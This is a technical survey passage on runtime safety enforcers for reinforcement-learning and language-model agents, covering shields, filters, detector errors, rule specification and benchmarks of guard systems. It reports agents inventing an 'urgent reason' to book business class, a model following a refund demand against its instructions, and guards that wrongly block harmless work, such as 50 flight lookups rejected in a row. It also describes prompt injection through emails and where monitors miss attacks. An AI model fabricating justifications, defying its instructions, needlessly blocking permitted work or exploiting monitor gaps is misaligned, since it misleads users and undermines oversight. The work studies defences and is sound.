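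Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a wall. Their stricter filter was implicit, with a learned fallback policy and a 100-step horizon. Across five seeds per task, it allowed no violations while the task policy was learning. The final return matched or exceeded that of ordinary SAC and CPO, a standard algorithm for constrained problems. On the circle, where pursuing reward brings the car close to the wall, the agent also learned much faster.

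The zero does not include the training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million simulated steps, compared with only 100,000 to 150,000 for the task policies. The comparison with CPO also has a weakness of the kind that Hamilton and colleagues criticise. CPO's networks had 64 units per layer and those of the other methods had 256, although the paper says model capacity was identical. The comparison with ordinary SAC does not have this problem.

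Zhang and colleagues tested how letting a policy adapt to their learned filter, FAITH, during training affects its performance. On a similar circle task with three seeds, a policy trained with the filter earned an average return of 19.2 and was safe in every test run. When they added the filter only after training, the return fell to 9.0 and the share of safe runs to 98.4%. Krasowski and Althoff found the same pattern with simulated ships, which reached their goals far less often in constructed encounters when enforcement began only after training.

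Zhang and colleagues then kept the finished filter fixed and trained a new policy through it. This policy earned 18.5 and was also safe in every run, so one filter can serve several policies. They cite the theorem of Oh and colleagues to show that a perfect filter would preserve the best safe return, but state that the theorem does not cover their learned filter.

### When to remove an enforcer

The guarantees of shields, perfect filters and methods such as RECREG hold only while the enforcer is running, however well the agent has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on even if the agent was penalized for every unsafe proposal, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give the same warning about filters.

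Good average results without the enforcer are not enough to justify removing it. In the study by Hamilton and colleagues, one group of SAC agents trained on the pendulum with a filter and no penalty had an average return of 983.9 with the filter and 982.8 without it. But the published mean and spread of the run lengths imply that one of the 1,000 unfiltered runs failed after about seven steps. Agents trained with a penalty for interventions had no failures in 1,000 runs. Those runs were split among ten agents, however, and an agent that succeeds in 100 runs could plausibly still have a 3% failure rate.

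If occasional violations are acceptable, an engineer can train with a penalty for interventions and then test the policy without the enforcer. The tests should count violations directly and include enough runs to check that the risk is acceptably low. Each trained agent should be tested separately, because how much an agent depends on the enforcer varies with the random seed.

If violations are not acceptable, removing the enforcer requires a proof that the policy itself is safe. Corsi and colleagues' verification method can prove this for part of the state space, but only for a fixed network, so the agent needs the enforcer again if it resumes learning. An engineer can also remove an enforcer when its rule no longer applies, such as after repairing the faulty motor in Chen's example. An agent that learned under the restriction may then need further training, because it may never have tried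 the actions that are now allowed.

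## Mistaken observations, mistaken rules and language-model agents

Every guarantee so far concerns only a rule and the labels that a program assigns to each situation, so an agent can satisfy the rule on its trace and still cause the harm the engineer wanted to prevent.

If a detector misses the water, the monitor lets the robot walk into it. If the rule omits a danger, the monitor won't prevent it even when the detector's labels are correct. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), for example, a language model wrote traffic rules, and its speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane, so a car could speed in any other lane without breaking that rule. It may also be impossible to guarantee that the agent satisfies all its rules. Suppose a robot has to report every leak within one minute but may not send a message until an operator approves it. If the operator takes two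 minutes, the robot has to break one of the rules.

### How detector errors add up

Suppose a detector misses each hazard with probability 1%, and the agent encounters 100 hazards. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one miss is about 63%, the same as the probability of at least one failure when a fixed threshold allows a 1% risk at each of 100 steps. To keep it below 1%, the detector must miss no more than about one hazard in 10,000.

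When the detector misses a hazard, a violation occurs only if the agent then proposes the unsafe action. If the agent does this at one hazard in ten, the probability of a violation falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Agents that have come to depend on an enforcer propose unsafe actions more often, so detector errors lead to the most violations with these agents.

Real detection errors are rarely independent. A camera facing a low sun may miss every hazard on one street and none on the next. In the extreme case, the detector misses all hazards in only 1% of runs and none in the others, but checking a second time with the same camera doesn't help in the runs with misses.

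A single wrong label can have lasting effects when a rule depends on history. Under ¬enter W light, one false "light on" lets the robot enter at any later time. If the detector makes this error at 1% of steps, a robot that waits outside a dark room for 100 steps has a 63% chance of being allowed to enter. Under the bomb rule, one missed bomb resets the count to zero, so the robot may stay too long.

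The usual remedy is to label doubtful cases conservatively, for example by treating a cell as water unless the detector gives a very high probability that it is dry. The shields of Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the robot's field of view conservatively. This approach causes false alarms. If the detector mislabels 5% of dry cells as water, a corridor of 20 dry cells looks passable only 36% of the time.

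Which label is cautious also depends on the rule. For the rule about entering dark rooms, it is "light off". But WiseML also has a rule that the robot must toggle the switch when the light is off, so a false "light off" could make it switch off a light that was on.

### Shields for partial observation

A shield can also account for what the agent cannot observe. It keeps a set of all states consistent with the observations and actions so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. If a robot in fog could be in either of two cells, and moving forward is safe in only one, the shield blocks the move until an observation rules out the unsafe cell. With n states there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so 20 states can produce about a million.

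Some rules can be enforced without memory of past observations. In the WiseML experiment, the robot saw only part of the grid, and its learning algorithm used a neural network with memory to combine observations over time. The water rule needed no memory because it concerns only the cell in front of the robot.

Tracking possible states works if observations are incomplete but correct. If the detector can miss water, a report of "no water" never rules it out, and an absolute shield would block every forward move. The shield then has to use probabilities. In the grids of Mallozzi and colleagues, a quarter of the free cells contained water. If a detector misses 1% of these cells and raises no false alarms, the probability that a cell it reports as dry contains water is

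(0.25 × 0.01) / (0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75) ≈ 0.33%.

A second, independent observation would reduce this to about 0.003%, and a probabilistic shield could compare the result with its threshold. But the guarantee then depends on the 1% being correct even in untested conditions.

### Rules that differ from what the engineer meant

Software can check whether a formula is grammatical, but Mallozzi and colleagues point out that it is much harder to ensure that the formula matches the engineer's intuition. Ready-made patterns, such as the four in WiseML, help because the engineer does not have to nest temporal operators by hand. The engineer still has to identify the dangers, choose the right patterns and fill in the right conditions.

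*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system in which a language model turns written requirements into formulas over a fixed vocabulary. As another safeguard, the system translates each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can review it. A reviewer can spot a wrong rule this way more easily than a missing one.

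ContrAgent also checks whether all the rules can hold together. If they can't, it lists the minimal unsatisfiable cores, which are sets of rules that conflict but would no longer conflict if any one of them were removed. Suppose one rule allows at most five calls to a search tool, another requires more than seven, and a hundred others concern refunds. The core contains only the two search rules, so the engineer can ignore the rest, but it doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

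This test only checks whether at least one trace satisfies all the rules, and an enforcer needs more than that. The two rules about reporting leaks pass the test because a trace on which the operator approves at once satisfies both. Finding their conflict requires solving a game like the one used to build a shield, with the operator as part of the environment. The conflict is then explained by a behaviour that defeats every strategy, in this case an operator who does not answer. The engineer can extend the deadline, let the robot send urgent messages without approval, or state as an assumption that the operator answers in time. With the last option, the proof still holds under the assumption, but the real operator may still answer too late.

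### Why language-model agents are a hard case

In a language-model agent, a large language model (LLM) chooses actions by writing tool calls, such as transfer(recipient = "Bob", amount = 100), which ordinary software executes. The arguments can contain any text, so a shield cannot list all possible actions. Nobody has a transition model that predicts what a customer will write or what a web page will contain.

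The labels are also harder to obtain. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives "authenticated", "budget exceeded" and "PII (personally identifiable information) exposed" as examples. An enforcer can usually determine the first two from a log of earlier calls and a running total. To decide whether a free-text message exposes sensitive data, it generally needs a classifier or another language model, either of which will sometimes be wrong.

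### Checking a payment before it happens

The rule "no payment before confirmation" is ¬pay W confirmed, the same pattern as the rule about the dark room. An enforcer such as ContrAgent checks it as follows:

1. The agent writes a call to the payment tool, and the enforcer intercepts it before the tool runs.
2. The enforcer computes the labels from the call and the history. "Pay" is true and "confirmed" is false.
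3. It adds the call to the trace provisionally. The automaton would enter its error state, so the enforcer rejects the call and removes it from the trace.
4. It sends the agent a message that the payment needs confirmation first.
5. The agent asks the user, who confirms. "Confirmed" becomes true, and the agent can repeat the call.

No transition model is necessary here. A rejected call changes nothing in the world, and the agent can always ask for confirmation, so checking one step ahead is enough.

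The formula is still too weak because one confirmation permits every later payment. A better rule tracks each recipient and amount separately. The MENTOR system (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach for travel bookings. The agent has to check the distance of each route before booking it, so checking Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

The label must also come from a trustworthy source. Anand and colleagues found that unshielded agents often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. Their enforcer accepts a reason only if it appears in the user's original request. Likewise, "confirmed" should depend on the user's reply, not on an argument the agent writes.

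Some rules require an action instead of forbidding one, such as eventually sending a receipt. During the run, the verdict stays "undecided". But agents usually end a task with a dedicated call, which MENTOR names "done". The enforcer turns the requirement into a safety property by blocking "done" until the agent has sent the receipt. The agent could still continue forever without sending it, so MENTOR limits the blocking. In one set of tests, it stopped blocking "done" after 25 calls.

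### AgentSpec

AgentSpec was an early general system of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the response is to ask the user. The response can also be to stop the agent, execute a predefined action or have the language model reconsider. The checks are small programs that can read the history, so AgentSpec can express rules about the order of events, but the programmer has to code them by hand.

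On SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks for a simulated robot, unguarded agents carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the category. With AgentSpec they carried out none, and they completed slightly fewer of the safe tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own risk descriptions, so the result shows that AgentSpec's rule language can express such rules, but it doesn't show that an engineer would think of them in advance.

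In a separate test, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs that agents wrote in response to risky instructions. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. Many of the programs that passed were also harmless, because the agent had not followed the risky instruction.

Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. For the household robot, these rules caught about 71% of unsafe cases, and about 96% of the cases they flagged were unsafe. The paper also describes the 96% figure as the share of risky cases stopped. One rule did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Some of the rules for programs protected only the sensitive files mentioned in the examples.

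Rules that are too general can also interrupt harmless work. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) checked recorded runs against temporal rules. Generic obligations in that study raised alarms on 29.3% of benign runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

### Enforcing temporal rules on tool calls

Later systems express rules about the order of tool calls directly in logic. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a call while the model is still writing it. If a solver finds that the call would break a rule, the model has to write another. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the purchase. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, against its instructions. With Agent-C, it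 refused and passed the case to a person.

On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance with the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks GPT-5 completed within the rules from 66.1% to 70.6%. With open-weight models, average conformance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, where agents have to follow the operating procedures of a bank, a hotel and five other services. The agents must refuse forbidden requests without refusing permitted ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing the procedures into the prompt raised the share of forbidden tasks that the agent handled safely from 32% to 94%, but reduced success on permitted tasks from 91% to 64%. A second language model that judged every call reduced success to 24%. ContrAgent reached 98% safety with almost no loss of success.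 Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, a company whose software ContrAgent builds on. The team derived the rules from the benchmark's own procedures, so the test hardly measures specification errors.

Enforcement can miss attacks when its labels are imperfect. In the AgentDojo benchmark, attackers hide commands in emails and other text that the agent reads. ContrAgent labels a recipient as untrusted if the name comes from such text and not from the user. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, ContrAgent would have reduced successful attacks from 47.7% to 11.1%. Across all the models in the study, most of the remaining attacks involved no malicious tool call to block. The rest used only legitimate values, which the label did not flag.

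MENTOR starts from a company manual written for people. One language model translates it into temporal rules and limits on call arguments, and another writes test runs and marks which ones comply. The models revise the rules until they match these verdicts or reach a limit on the number of rounds. An algorithm then solves a game between the agent, which chooses the calls, and the environment, which determines their results. The game can be small because it includes only the results that the rules depend on, such as whether a distance is below 500 km. As in *Follow the STARs*, the solution is a strategy template, which marks unsafe calls and calls that make progress. When MENTOR blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one.

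Anand and colleagues counted a task as reliably solved only if all five attempts succeeded. On airline tasks from their MANTRA benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini reliably solved 34% without MENTOR and 61% with it. On retail tasks, the figures were 21% and 40%. With MENTOR, the delay per call usually stayed within normal variation, but for one model in one domain it rose from 19 to 29 seconds.

MENTOR uses another language model to label the free-text results of tool calls, and its performance can depend heavily on which model does the labelling. In one domain, Qwen3 succeeded in three out of three attempts on 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but on only 2% to 7% with each of five weaker labellers. Without a shield, Qwen3 succeeded in five out of five attempts on 33% of tasks, so it did much worse with a poorly labelled shield than with none. In the retail domain, the choice of labeller made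 little difference.

The agent's success also depends on the quality of the rules. In a third domain, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks when Claude Opus 5 had written the rules, and on 34% when a weaker model had written them. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on test runs does not prove that the rules are correct. If both models misread the manual in the same way, their verdicts agree even though the rules are wrong.

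### Predicting a violation

Checking one call at a time can reveal a problem too late to prevent a violation, as with the car at the cliff. If a household robot must not be away from the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, it has to turn back well before the limit.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) replaces the missing transition model with one learned from recorded runs. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no labels, such as "stove on" and "in kitchen", and counts how often one combination follows another. It uses these frequencies to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If the probability falls below a threshold, the system either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table includes both versions, with a threshold of 90%.

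| System and benchmark | Unsafe outcomes, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, SafeAgentBench | 0–79% → 0%, by category | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks | About 1 ms per check |
| ContrAgent, SOPBench | 68% → 2% of forbidden tasks | 91% → 90% of permitted tasks | 0.135 s per task |
| ProbGuard with warnings, SafeAgentBench | 40.6% → 14.1% | 59.4% → 47.7% | Under 50 ms per decision, plus the model's reply |
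| ProbGuard with stopping, SafeAgentBench | 40.6% → 2.6% | 59.4% → 10.4% | Under 50 ms per decision |

The results for the two systems tested on SafeAgentBench are not directly comparable, because AgentSpec's completion figure covers a separate group of safe tasks. The ProbGuard rows show that stopping the agent can leave many tasks unfinished. At this threshold, 87% of runs ended safely but without completing the task. An agent that received warnings could change its plan, but it could also ignore them.

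The threshold is hard to set. In tests with driving software that does not use a language model, the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 0% at a threshold of 30%, 75% at 50% and 100% at 70%. At the 30% threshold, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds across scenarios.

ProbGuard used 30 recorded runs per task, but its statistical guarantee would require at least 530 for the household robot. Even with enough data, the guarantee would not cover labels that omit something important. The learned frequencies also describe only one agent, so a new language model would require new recordings.

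### Enforcement during training or only at deployment

AgentSpec, Agent-C, ContrAgent, MENTOR and ProbGuard all enforce rules on agents whose language models are already trained, so the agents have not learned how to respond to a block. In tests by Anand and colleagues, AgentSpec rejected a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of those the agent failed to book any flight. In another run, DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call, rejected 50 calls in a row because it wrongly required the user's confirmation even for looking up flights.

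*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same temporal rules in training and at deployment. At deployment, its milder enforcer blocks a call with a warning but allows it if the agent repeats it, which improved compliance for five of seven models. A stricter version, which ends the run after repeated violations, gave the worst compliance of the three settings for four of the seven models because the agent had no chance to recover.

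In training, the rules only affect the reward. Half of the reward is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies, and the rest depends on the answer and on similarity to a correct run. A small Qwen3 model gained 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on types of task it had not trained on. Nothing blocked its mistakes during training, but they were harmless because its tools only did arithmetic. If the tools made real payments, the same training would also need an enforcer.
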